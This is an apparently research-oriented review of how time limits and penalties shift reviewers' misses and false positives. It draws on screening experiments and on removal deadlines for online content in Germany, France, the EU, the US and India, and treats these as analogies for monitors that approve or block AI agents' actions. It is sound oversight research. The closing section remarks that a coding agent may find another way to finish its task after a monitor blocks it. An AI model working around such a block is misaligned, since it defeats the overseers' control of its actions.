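In a second experiment, 60 new students each worked under a single time limit of 4, 2 or 1 seconds. Sensitivity was lower only at 1 second, where accuracy was about 75%, compared with 85% at the longer limits. The time limit had no overall effect on the students' lean toward one answer, which again grew during the session at 4 and 2 seconds.

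Fysh and Bindemann found the same drift, and in their first experiment it was larger than any effect of the time targets. Between the first and last blocks of 40 pairs, the students' wrong approvals rose from 26% to 47% and their wrong blocks fell from 34% to 19%, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Because only 3 pairs in each block were mismatches, the average number of errors per block fell from about 13 to 8. A supervisor who counted only total errors would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in wrong approvals.

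This drift probably does not explain the lean at short limits in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment. They balanced the order, with some students going from 8 seconds to 2 and others from 2 to 8, so the 8- and 2-second targets each came first for some students and last for others, and the 6- and 4-second targets came in the middle. Still, only one of these four face-matching experiments found that the lean depended on the limit, and the difference was reliable only between 6 and 4 seconds. The limits may also have been too loose for a clear test, because students given 8 seconds took only about 3 seconds on average.

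Nobody has established why the drift occurs. Bindemann and colleagues report that in earlier work, telling people whether their answers were right prevented it, but rest breaks did not. The drift resembles the way developers come to approve agents' commands by habit. If a test of human reviewers always put the tightest time limit last, researchers could easily mistake such a habit for an effect of the limit.

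### Professional screeners and officers

Professionals make the same kinds of error. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, 30 officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Officers with more years in the job did no better.

Airports can measure misses during normal work because their software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues used these records in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023) to follow 22 screeners who worked for up to an hour at a stretch, with a limit of 20 seconds per bag. The screeners' hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, they sped up and caught fewer of the fictional weapons as the session went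 on. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, the hit rate similarly fell from 94% to 87% over half an hour when screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute.

The screeners also sent a smaller share of all bags for hand searches as time passed. This suggests that false positives fell while misses rose, as they would if the screeners had become more willing to approve bags. But the records don't show which of the rejected bags were harmless, so they can't confirm this explanation.

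These effects may be small in practice. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 test images that 1,482 professionals judged over two years. Hit rates fell with time on the task, and fell faster under a heavy workload, but the differences between individual screeners were much larger. The airport's system had no data on false alarms. Both field studies measured the effect of a busy queue and did not compare different time limits.

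### What decides which error grows

The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that when people look for signs of danger and approve if they find none, hurrying them tends to raise the miss rate more than the false-positive rate. The luggage experiment shows this most clearly, although its timeout default also raised misses relative to false positives.

A shorter time limit can add more wrong blocks than misses. If the luggage results applied to 100,000 actions of which 100 were dangerous, the shorter limit would add about 9 misses and 4,000 wrong blocks. These error rates would probably change, though, because people adjust to how often they see a threat. A research abstract in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* reports that observers miss more targets when targets are rare, and that they raise more false alarms in a simulated baggage search when 98% of bags contain a target. Experiments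 in which half the bags hold weapons may therefore understate misses and overstate false alarms at a real checkpoint.

Time pressure could have the opposite effect if the reviewer had to find something before approving an action, rather than before blocking it. Suppose a reviewer allows an agent to delete a file only after finding the user's permission somewhere in a long conversation. A reviewer that stopped searching before reaching that permission would wrongly block the deletion. None of these experiments tested this. Unfinished searches also don't fully explain the face-matching results. People who stop at the first difference they notice should be quicker to answer "different" than "same", but the students were generally quicker to answer "same".

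Unequal penalties for the two errors could also reverse the direction, but these experiments did not test them. In the luggage experiment and the four student face-matching experiments, participants earned course credit or a small fee regardless of their answers, so they had no financial reason to avoid one mistake more than the other.

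## Germany's 24-hour rule for unlawful posts

Social media companies in Germany faced very unequal penalties for the two errors, unlike the volunteers in the screening experiments. From January 2018, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave companies 24 hours after a complaint to remove a manifestly unlawful post, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failure. It set no fine for removing a lawful post. Critics therefore predicted over-removal, which in AI monitoring terms means more false positives (lawful posts removed) in exchange for fewer misses (unlawful posts left up).

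### How the law worked

The German parliament passed the law in 2017, after online hatred against refugees had grown and voluntary agreements with the platforms had disappointed the justice minister. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains that the law listed about twenty existing speech offences, including defamation and calls for violence, and made large platforms help enforce them. It created no new offences and covered social networks with more than two million users in Germany.

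When a platform received a complaint about a post, it had to judge whether the post broke one of the listed criminal laws. From the time of the complaint, it had 24 hours to delete a manifestly unlawful post or block it in Germany, and usually seven days for any other unlawful post. It could take longer if the answer depended on disputed facts, such as whether a damaging claim was true, or if it passed the case to a recognised outside body. The official explanation of the law called a post manifestly unlawful if it could be recognised as unlawful without in-depth examination, but did not specify how much examination counts as in-depth.

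If a platform missed the deadline, the post stayed up (the system failed open), but at the platform's own risk. Griffin stresses in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* that a single late or wrong decision could not lead to a fine, because the offence was failing to run an adequate complaints procedure. The maximum fine was €5 million, which German law allows to be increased tenfold for companies.

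The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024, has superseded the German law and has no general 24-hour deadline. In *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, Mchangama (2024), a critic of both laws, welcomes the Act's requirements for clear moderation rules and better appeals.

### Why the penalties favour removal

As with an AI agent's actions, a reviewer should require less evidence to remove a post when a miss is worse relative to a wrongful removal. Suppose a miss, which risks a fine, is 19 times as bad for a platform as a wrongful removal, which annoys a user. The platform should then remove every post with more than a 5% chance of being unlawful, even though most posts near that threshold are lawful.

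This would be true even without a deadline, but a deadline adds to the problem by leaving more posts in doubt. A reviewer who thinks a post has a 20% chance of being unlawful might become almost certain either way after asking a lawyer or the person who wrote it. Without time to ask, a 20% chance is enough reason to remove the post.

Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018) note in *NetzDG-Berichte* that the law attached no legal consequences to removing too much. Users could sue, but a Munich appeal court generally left it to them to prove that a removal under house rules was unjustified, according to *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, an independent evaluation of the law by Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021). YouTube told the evaluators that heavy fines and short, rigid deadlines together gave it strong incentives to block posts when in doubt.

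Martin Eifert, who evaluated the law for the justice ministry, thought this fear exaggerated because only systematic failure could lead to a fine, so a platform had little reason to worry about getting one hard case wrong. Griffin adds that removing posts without checking their legality would arguably also have broken the law, which required that check. Liesching and colleagues reply that the official guidelines on fines did not say how many wrong decisions amounted to systematic failure. They argue that a platform handling hundreds of thousands of complaints would almost certainly make enough mistakes for an official to collect as evidence of it.

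The risk of being fined for leaving unlawful posts up seems to have been small. By early 2021 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, had not fined any platform for this. Griffin reports that Facebook received two fines, but for steering users away from the law's complaint form and for omitting the resulting complaints from its published figures. Platforms could not have known in 2018 how lenient the office would be, so the threat of fines may still have influenced them.

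### What the platforms reported

The law required platforms to publish figures every six months. The first reports cover January to June 2018.

| Platform | Posts reported | Posts removed | Share of removals within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 (21.2%) | 76.4% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 (27.1%) | 93.0% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 (10.8%) | 97.9% |

Facebook's last figure counts complaints, each of which could cover several posts. Its totals are so low because it put the complaint form beside its company information, away from the posts, and warned users that false statements could be punishable.

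All three platforms rejected most of what users reported, and members of the governing parties took this as a sign that over-removal had not happened. A low removal rate doesn't show that, however. If π is the share of reported posts that are unlawful, then

removal rate = π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

YouTube's 27% would fit a platform where 20% of the posts received were unlawful, and which caught 95% of those and wrongly removed 10% of the lawful ones. About 30% of its removals would then be mistakes. It would also fit a platform where 40% of the posts received were unlawful, and which caught 65% of those and wrongly removed 2% of the lawful ones. About 4% of that platform's removals would be mistakes, but it would miss 35% of the unlawful posts. The platforms' reports don't give π, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

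The platforms seldom decided whether a removed post was unlawful. They checked each complaint against their own house rules first, and applied German criminal law only if the post did not break them. In the second half of 2020, Facebook removed 1,122 posts under its house rules and 154 under the law. At YouTube, the share of reported posts blocked under the law fell from 7.5% in early 2018 to 0.6% in late 2020, while the overall removal rate stayed between 22% and 27%.

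Platforms' own rules are often broader than the criminal law. Facebook's hate speech rule covered harmful stereotypes and calls to exclude people, whereas the German offence requires something more, such as incitement to hatred or an attack on human dignity. Removing a lawful post can therefore be a mistake by the standard of the criminal law but not by the platform's rules.

Liesching and colleagues suspect that platforms used these broader rules to escape the risk of fines. A platform that removes a doubtful post under its own rules doesn't have to decide whether the post is criminal. Heldt gives more ordinary reasons for the practice, namely that applying one set of rules everywhere is cheaper than applying German law and lets a platform delete a post worldwide. All three platforms already banned hate speech before the law existed, so the law can at most have made them widen those bans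 or apply them more strictly.

### Deciding within a day

Liesching and colleagues put more weight on speed. The platforms generally made 80% to 95% of their removals within 24 hours and hardly used the extra time the law allowed for difficult cases. In the second half of 2020, YouTube sent eight cases to the outside review body, Facebook sent one and Twitter sent none. YouTube said it had preferred to remove posts at once, even in doubtful cases, to avoid possible fines.

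That admission is some evidence, but YouTube disliked the law and had reason to blame it. It also rejected about three quarters of complaints, so it can't have treated every complaint as a reason for doubt. The platforms were already fast before the law. The Counter Extremism Project's *NetzDG 2.0* (2020) reports the results of an official test from 2016 and 2017, in which YouTube removed 90% of the unlawful posts reported to it, including 82% within a day. Facebook removed 39%, including 31% within a day. First-day removals made up about 91% of YouTube's total and 79% of Facebook's, close to the 93% and 76% in the first reports under the law.

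Under a voluntary code from May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had already agreed with the European Commission to review reports of illegal content within 24 hours (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*), but no fines backed the agreement.

The 24-hour deadline is also a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a post. According to Heldt, Twitter had just over 50 people working on complaints under the law. If they shared the 264,818 complaints from early 2018 equally, each would have handled about 42 per working day, or one every eleven minutes. When complaints arrive at a steady rate, a longer deadline allows a longer queue, but reviewers get more time per post only if the company hires more of them. In the luggage experiment, by contrast, the limit applied to the inspection itself.

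After hackers broke into Twitter in July 2020, the company restricted its staff's access to internal tools and a backlog built up. About a quarter of the removals in that half-year came more than a week after the complaint, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the half-year before. Yet the removal rate fell only from 16.0% to 14.6%. Missing the deadline on a large scale made little difference to how much Twitter removed, but the late posts had mostly been waiting, so this can't show what more careful reading would have done.

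The official evaluation and the independent one drew opposite conclusions from such figures. In a parliamentary question, the FDP-Fraktion (2021), the liberal group in the German parliament, quoted Eifert's official evaluation and the government's own report. Eifert had written that systematic over-removal remained "mere speculation" without a thorough review of the posts, and the government reported no signs of it. Liesching and colleagues object that Eifert had not examined the posts either. They conclude that the signs point more towards over-removal than against it, but accept that it is very hard to prove. Eifert was right that the evidence was missing, but an evaluation that did not examine the removed posts is weak evidence that they were removed correctly.

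### The lawful comments among the deleted ones

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that Mchangama directs, examined deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and classified them as legal or illegal. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted comments on Facebook and 98.9% of those on YouTube were legal. Across the three countries and two platforms, the legal share ranged from 87.5% to 99.7%.

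The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's administrator or the user had deleted a comment, or why. Mchangama suggests that fear of fines made platforms too cautious, but a newspaper may also have cleared insults off its page, users may have regretted their remarks, and some lawful comments may have broken house rules.

The content of the deleted comments is another reason for doubt, because more than 56% were general expressions of opinion, with no attack on anyone and no hate speech. A reviewer worried about fines would probably remove posts that might be criminal. A comment that merely supports a controversial candidate isn't a borderline case, so that worry doesn't explain its deletion very well.

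Mchangama argues that platforms probably made many of the deletions, since Meta, Facebook's owner, reported finding nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on in early 2024 before any user complained. If that pattern also held in the sample, it would weaken the case against the deadline, because the 24-hour limit applied only after a complaint.

Neither France nor Sweden had a law with such consequences for platforms. France's Constitutional Council had struck down the removal deadlines in a law modelled on the German one. Yet at least 87.5% of deleted comments were legal in those countries too, so the German law isn't needed to explain most of the deletion of legal comments. The law could explain why the German figures were higher, but the comparison is weak evidence for this, because the share of deleted comments that are legal depends on how many unlawful comments people post as well as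 on how readily someone deletes legal ones.

For example, suppose people post 100,000 comments, of which 100 are unlawful, and moderators delete 90% of the unlawful ones and 1% of the lawful ones. About 92% of the deleted comments are lawful. If only 10 comments are unlawful and the deletion rates stay the same, that share rises to about 99%. A law that deterred people from posting unlawful comments could therefore make over-removal look worse without causing any extra wrongful deletions. Comparing Germany with France and Sweden could also hide an effect of the law, because platforms that tightened their worldwide house rules in response to it would have deleted more lawful comments in all three countries.

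### The unlawful posts that stayed up

If platforms removed posts whenever they had doubts, they should have removed nearly all the unlawful ones. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online, tested this between 31 January and 14 February 2020. Its researchers searched by hand for material showing the logos of organisations banned in Germany, excluded news reports and commentary, and reported 92 items to the platforms through the law's complaint forms. Each complaint cited the official ban.

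YouTube blocked or deleted only 28 of the 80 items it received, or 35%. It sometimes blocked one video but left up a nearly identical one. Facebook blocked both photos reported to it, and Instagram deleted all ten profiles, so the three platforms together blocked or deleted 43.5% of the items. By 22 April YouTube had blocked everything on the list. It probably didn't do so because it had more time to think, since by then most of the videos from one banned group carried a notice citing an official order.

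The test included no lawful posts, so it doesn't provide a false-positive rate. With YouTube's hit rate of 35%, the criterion c is positive, meaning a lean towards leaving posts up, unless the false-positive rate on comparable lawful posts was above 65%. Such a high rate seems very unlikely, because YouTube rejected about three quarters of all complaints. YouTube also treated near-identical videos differently, which suggests inconsistent reviewing. This can lead reviewers both to miss unlawful posts and to remove lawful ones.

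Larger official tests found many misses too. In each of three half-years, a contractor for the Federal Office of Justice reported about 1,000 posts it considered clearly unlawful. The platforms removed 19% in early 2019, 45% in late 2019 and 50.5% in early 2020. In the last round, they removed 78.3% of the posts with banned propaganda or symbols, but only 29.5% of those with insults and defamation. Insults usually take more context to judge, so a policy of removing posts when in doubt should have raised the second figure.

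Liesching and colleagues, who obtained the test reports through a freedom of information request, have serious doubts about them. The reports don't identify the posts or explain how anyone judged them unlawful, although the office said a law firm had been involved. If some of the insults were lawful, platforms were right to leave them up. The rise from 19% to 50.5% is also hard to interpret, because the first round left out banned symbols, the category in which platforms later did best. But the deadline and the maximum fine were the same in all three rounds, so neither can explain the change by itself.

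### Before and after the law

Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared what people posted before and after the law. They collected 811,332 German tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the word for "refugee" and used a Google program to score each one for toxicity, roughly the share of readers who would find it rude or disrespectful. After the law took effect, the toxicity of tweets by users whose earlier tweets had been especially toxic fell, relative to everyone else's, by about 19% of the average level. For followers of the far-right party AfD, the relative fall was about 5%.

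The law therefore seems to have had an effect on Twitter, but the study can't show which error changed. The researchers could collect only tweets that had survived, so the fall in toxicity combines removals with people writing more mildly. Toxicity is also different from illegality. "These refugees should get out of Germany" scores 0.84 out of 1, not far below a version that calls refugees scum (0.92). The average would fall whether Twitter removed more unlawful tweets or more harsh but lawful ones.

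The researchers found no sign that users talked more about censorship or withdrew from controversial topics, which is mildly reassuring. Still, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that removing posts may distort online speech. Some users may have adapted to the rule. ISD's *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* reports that openly racist far-right posts became rarer after October 2017, while posts in coordinated hate campaigns rose from about 90,000 to 300,000 a month.

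### Separating the deadline from the fine

The most direct evidence concerns the complaint system. In the official test from late 2019, every platform except YouTube was more likely to remove posts reported through the law's own form than through the ordinary link. When the Counter Extremism Project reported two photos from a Facebook profile, Facebook blocked both within hours but left up about 400 similar, unreported photos in the same profile. Whether and how users complained determined which posts were reviewed under the law.

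The fines gave platforms a reason to lower their threshold for removal, and YouTube said it had responded to them. The fall in toxicity is consistent with this. But many unlawful posts stayed up, which suggests that platforms did not have a general policy of removing every doubtful post. No study has measured how many lawful posts were removed because of the fines.

The effect of the 24-hour deadline is even harder to isolate, because it took full effect together with the fines. The voluntary code of 2016 was close to a deadline without a fine. Under it, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed an average of 43% of the unlawful posts in the official test. Under the law, the averages for the same three platforms were 23%, 39% and 50%. The test posts and methods differed too much to infer from these averages what the fines added.

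The law allowed seven days for posts that were not manifestly unlawful, under the same threat of fines. If platforms had used those days, researchers could have compared quick and slow decisions on similar borderline posts. But platforms decided so many cases on the first day that there was little to compare. A 2021 change to the law gave users the right to challenge a removal. This increased platforms' incentive to avoid wrongful removals without changing the deadline, so a fall in lawful posts removed would have suggested that the penalties, rather than the time limit, had been causing those removals. The evaluations by Eifert and by Liesching and colleagues came too early to test this.

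## One-hour and 48-hour removal rules in France, the European Union and the United States

Germany's law (NetzDG) combined a deadline with heavy fines and left platforms to judge which posts were unlawful. France, the European Union and the United States have arranged these elements differently. Under some of their rules, an authority judges the content before the time limit begins, so the limit covers only the removal.

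| Rule | Time limit | Who judges the content | Penalty for leaving it up | Remedy for a wrong removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Avia law, official requests | 1 hour | Public authority | One year in prison and €250,000 | Appeal, in practice after removal |
| France, Avia law, user reports | 24 hours | Platform | €250,000 for each failure | No court involved before removal |
| EU, Regulation 2021/784 | 1 hour | Public authority | Set by each country (in France, one year in prison and €250,000) | Challenge after removal, with a copy kept for restoration |
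| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | Platform | Up to $53,088 per violation | No restoration procedure in the Act |

### Why France's Constitutional Council rejected two deadlines

The French parliament adopted the Avia law in May 2020. Under the existing law, an authority could ask a website or hosting company to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material and, if it was still up after 24 hours, have internet providers block access to it. The Avia law cut the 24 hours to one and made failure to comply a crime. It also gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech or sexual content after a user reported it.

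The Constitutional Council struck down both duties on 18 June 2020, before either took effect, but it did not object to their purpose. *Constitutional Council blocks online hate law* (Blocman, 2020) notes that the Council recognised for the first time that glorifying terrorism and spreading pornographic images of children are abuses of free expression that seriously harm public order.

The Council gave three reasons for rejecting the one-hour duty, according to the English translation in Breyer's *French law on illegal content online ruled unconstitutional*. The authority alone decided whether content was unlawful, even when this was not obvious. An appeal did not suspend the request, and a host could not get a court decision within the hour. A host that missed the deadline also risked a year in prison and a €250,000 fine. A host that believed a request was mistaken would therefore have had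 to remove the content before a court could rule on it.

The 24-hour duty required platforms to examine every report, however many arrived, against a long list of offences, some of them legally technical or dependent on context. The Council called 24 hours "extremely short" for this work. The fine applied from the first failure, and the clause meant to excuse some mistakes was too unclear to rely on. The Council concluded that these rules, taken together, could only push platforms to take down whatever users reported, even when it was not manifestly unlawful.

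The size of the fine makes this easy to believe. If every failure had led to the full €250,000 fine, leaving up a post with a 1% chance of being manifestly unlawful would have carried an expected penalty of €2,500, and few single posts are worth that much to a platform. Under the German law, a single wrong decision could not lead to a fine.

France's human rights commission had likewise warned that very high fines and a short time for evaluation would push platforms towards over-censorship, according to the Library of Congress' *France* (2020). The commission also objected that algorithms and barely trained moderators would make decisions that belonged to judges.

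Both bodies were predicting from incentives, because neither had any removals under the law to examine. The Council also based its conclusion on the combination of the deadline, the difficulty of the judgment, the fine and the lack of a legal excuse, so it's not possible to tell from that conclusion how much over-removal the deadline alone would have caused.

Two years later, in its *Décision n° 2022-841 DC du 13 août 2022*, the same Council upheld the French law implementing the EU's rules on terrorist content, which allowed one-hour removal orders with the same prison term and fine. This time the authority had to give detailed reasons, and an independent official received every order and could challenge a doubtful one in court. A court had to rule on a challenge within 72 hours, and the host had to preserve the removed content so that it could restore it if the challenge succeeded.

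In its 2022 decision, the Council reviewed the choices that the EU had left to France, such as which authority issues orders and how heavy the penalties are. It did not directly rule on the one-hour limit, which came from the EU's Regulation. The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, did consider the limit. It accepted that one hour makes it practically impossible to have a court suspend an order in time, but held that this alone does not disproportionately restrict free expression, given the immediate danger of terrorist content and the remedies available afterwards.

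### How a one-hour order works

Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since 2022, covers terrorist content on services that host material for the public. A national authority, usually a police or intelligence agency, decides that an item is terrorist content and sends the host a removal order with its reasons. The host must remove the item, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. If the authority has never sent that host an order, it must normally explain the procedure to the host at least 12 hours before sending the first one.

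The host must comply with a removal order even if it disagrees with the authority. It can delay only if it is unable to comply or if the order contains obvious errors or too little information. In those cases, the one-hour limit starts once the problem is solved.

Any review of the judgment itself comes later. The host or the person who posted the item can go to court. If the order came from another country, they can also ask the authority in the host's own country to examine it, and that authority must give a reasoned decision within 72 hours. If it finds that the order seriously or manifestly violates the Regulation or fundamental rights, the order loses its legal effect.

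Authorities can also send a referral, which flags an item to a host and lets the host decide under its own rules whether to remove it. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026, compared with more than 3,400 removal orders.

### Why six successful objections don't give an error rate

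Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) issued 245 removal orders in 2025. According to heise's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026), hosts carried out all but 0.8% of them, or about two. The BKA received objections to six orders, and all six objections succeeded.

Six of the 245 orders (2.4%) were contested, and all six objections succeeded, but neither 2.4% nor 100% is the share of orders that were wrong. People are more likely to object when they have a strong case, so the six aren't representative of the other 239. Nobody has published an independent check of those 239, which may have gone uncontested because they were correct or because the host didn't care to argue. The figures also don't include the reasons the six objections succeeded, which could be that the content was lawful or that the order had a formal defect.

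Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from the German regulator that supervises hosts, explains that the BKA usually sends a referral before a removal order. Orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025 because hosts removed more content at the referral stage. The BKA sent about 29,792 referrals in 2025, and hosts complied with more than nine in ten. The remaining orders may therefore contain an unusually large share of disputed cases, and the order figures don't include mistakes among the referrals.

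The apparent error rate of German hosts' own measures against terrorist content depends heavily on whether restorations are counted as a share of complaints or of removals. In 2025, hosts removed 10,562 items under these measures, received complaints about 42 removals and restored the content in seven cases, or 17% of complaints but 0.07% of removals. For 2024, Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025) reports 16,771 removals, 141 complaints and 20 restorations, or 14% of complaints and 0.12% of removals. The true share of wrong removals could be well above 0.07% or 0.12% if most people whose posts are removed never complain.

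The social network X reported that it received 15 removal orders under the Regulation in 2025 and carried out all of them. It also reported bringing four administrative or court proceedings, and six reinstatements that resulted from such proceedings. The report does not link the reinstatements to particular orders, and some may concern orders from earlier years, so six out of 15 may not be the share of 2025 orders that were reversed.

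To measure the effect of the one-hour limit, researchers would need to know how many wrong removal orders hosts would have stopped with more time. Even a reliable error rate for the orders would mostly measure the judgment of the authorities that issued them.

### What hosts do with the hour

For *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts who work with the rule, from public authorities, hosting companies, civil society and universities. FRA does not claim that they represent the EU or the industry as a whole. The interviews can show how wrong removals happen, but not how often.

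One company said it always removes the content first and reviews it afterwards. Another said it would simply remove the content within minutes. Some large companies try to assess the content before acting but find an hour too short. One of their experts said they often needed to ask an authority for its reasoning, especially when an item did not look like terrorist content, but usually had to remove the item before the answer came.

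Smaller hosts seem even less likely to resist. An expert from one small company said that the risk of being fined for slowness leads to a "better safe than sorry" approach. Under the Regulation, an authority can also classify a host that has received two orders within 12 months as "exposed to terrorist content" and require it to take extra measures against such content. FRA found that this prospect may lead hosts to remove lawful posts in advance. Some interviewees also thought that hosts comply with voluntary referrals, without really assessing them, to avoid a formal order.

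The authorities' conduct raises doubts about whether every order is urgent. Some interviewees said that authorities collect items and send many orders at once, which leaves the host one hour for the whole batch. Officials described delays of 15 minutes to a couple of days, and some considered up to 24 hours acceptable. If an authority can wait before sending an order and then accept a day's delay, the host could probably have used some of that time to check the content.

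FRA recommends letting hosts challenge a removal order before they take the content down if they have a well-founded concern that it is not terrorist. It also recommends a further evaluation once people have used the court remedies, because nobody had challenged a removal order in court at the time of its research.

The European Commission has completed its own evaluation, which InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) lists as COM(2026) 643, dated 26 November. The Brussels Times, citing the evaluation, reports that as of April 2025 hosts had taken content down in 92% of cases after an order. This figure measures compliance and would be just as high if many of the orders were wrong. In February 2026 the Commission had said it would consider revising the Regulation on the basis of the evaluation.

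### The American 48-hour duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate photos and videos shared without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI or other software. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this rule on 19 May 2026, and the FTC (2026) warns of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The week before, it had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The day after enforcement began, it announced warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

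The case for a short limit is that the harm grows while the image is online. People can copy it to other sites, and the victim must make a new request for each copy. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment*, a commentary on similar rules in India, observes that deepfakes and intimate images spread in minutes, while complaint systems are much slower. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says the American law protects people, especially children, from exploitation and extortion. A correct decision after two weeks may be of little use to someone being blackmailed with an image.

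Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful images because they have too little time to investigate. Platforms must decide whether the image is intimate, whether the request comes from the person shown or their representative, and whether the person shown consented to publication, which is seldom clear from the image itself. Playboy's request page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, calls for a signature, the location of the content, contact details and a brief good-faith statement that there was no consent, all of which a false request could include.

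The penalties also favour removal. The FTC's complaint site accepts reports about platforms that leave images up or have no request process, but it has no equivalent complaint for a person whose lawful picture was removed. The Act protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. The duty to remove identical copies helps victims, but it also means one mistaken decision can take down every copy of a lawful picture on the platform.

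The 48-hour limit gives a reviewer twice as long as the Avia law's 24-hour duty, with only one kind of content to consider. This should make the obvious cases easier. In a dispute over consent, however, the extra hours improve the decision only if the platform uses them to contact the people involved. A platform that removes every image on request would do the same if it had a week.

As with the German figures, researchers can't settle the argument between victims and critics using removal totals. They would need to examine a sample of images from both granted and rejected removal requests and establish whether the people shown had consented.

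### Removing first and checking later

Delay and wrongful removal both do harm, and the odds rule for blocking an agent's action also shows when it makes sense to remove content before checking it. Suppose an item has a probability p of being unlawful, and a proper check takes a day. Let H be the harm that an unlawful item does in that day if it stays up, and W the harm of keeping a lawful item offline for the day. Removing first has the lower expected harm when

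p / (1 − p) > W / H

If an item has a 20% chance of being unlawful, removing it first makes sense only if H is more than four times W. If an authority has already examined the item and is right 95% of the time, removing it first makes sense unless W is at least 19 times H.

H varies widely between items. FRA's main example of the need for speed is the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the attacker streamed live. Interviewees from every professional group accepted that hosts must act quickly to stop footage of attacks from spreading, but some questioned whether other terrorist content is equally urgent. A propaganda video that has been online for two years will probably do little extra harm in one more day. A single limit for both kinds of content will therefore be too slow for attack footage or needlessly fast for old propaganda.

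The calculation also assumes that someone checks the item the next day and restores it if it is lawful. With an appeal system, this happens only if someone appeals. If hosts wrongly remove 100 lawful posts, ten owners appeal and nine win, then 90% of appeals succeed but 91 lawful posts stay offline. For those posts, the harm is much greater than W, which covers only one day.

FRA found several reasons why people might not appeal. They may not know why their post was removed, or they may have to bring a case in another country. Hosts may have little interest in defending a user's post. Online content also loses relevance quickly, so a late victory is less worthwhile. In France, a person has 48 hours to challenge an order under the Regulation and the court has 72 hours to rule, so even this fast procedure can take five days, by which time a post about a recent protest may have few readers left.

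Being able to restore removed content is still an advantage over deleting it permanently. It limits the harm of some false positives, although it doesn't make the original decision more accurate. Removing a wrongly left-up post on appeal doesn't limit the harm in the same way, because people have already seen and copied it.

### India's shorter deadlines

Researchers could best measure a deadline's effect by studying a law that changed only the deadline. The Avia law would have shortened an existing limit from 24 hours to one, but it also added a criminal penalty, and it never took effect. India came closer in February 2026. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* reports that the government cut the time for complying with official takedown directions from 36 hours to three. For certain complaints, including those about non-consensual intimate images, it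 cut the limit from 24 hours to two.

Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes new requirements, alongside the 3-hour deadline, to label AI-generated material and to detect some content proactively. A rise in removals could therefore come from the new detection systems rather than from hurried decisions. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying only material that is not AI-generated, but a platform that rebuilds its moderation for AI-generated content may well change how it treats other content.

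Comparing the two cuts could still be useful. Under an official direction, the platform knows what to remove, but it must decide for itself whether a complaint is right. If hurried judgment causes wrong removals, the shorter limit should increase them more among complaints than among official directions. To test this, independent reviewers would need to assess samples of both from before and after the change.

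### A limit on deciding and a limit on acting

The EU's one-hour limit starts after the authority has made its decision. The authority can spend a week translating a video and consulting specialists, and shortening the host's limit to ten minutes would not reduce the evidence behind that decision. The laboratory and luggage experiments, in which less time meant lower sensitivity (d′), are therefore weak evidence about how accurate the orders are.

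A time limit on acting can still increase wrong removals by leaving the host no time to review orders. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 orders concern lawful content. With one hour and no review, the host would remove all 1,000 items. With a day to review them, it might recognise 30 of the 50 lawful items, but might also wrongly dispute 29 of the 950 valid orders. Wrong removals would fall from 50 to 20, but 29 terrorist items would stay up for longer. How much this matters depends on how good the authority's decisions are, how much the host's review would improve on them, and how many mistakes people correct afterwards.

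The Avia law's 24-hour duty and the American 48-hour duty limit the time for the decision itself. The platform has to gather the evidence, weigh it and act before the deadline, so a shorter limit can reduce sensitivity. The penalties can also lower the platform's threshold for removal.

Most monitors of AI agents face this second kind of limit, because the time allowed runs from the agent's proposed action to the monitor's verdict. A rule requiring a system to halt an agent within one second of a "block" verdict would be a limit of the first kind and would not make the verdict less accurate. The remedies for errors also differ, since a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code may be able to find another way to finish its task within minutes of a wrong block, while the author of a wrongly removed post may wait days for a court.

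## Language models accepting or rejecting samples under an enforced deadline

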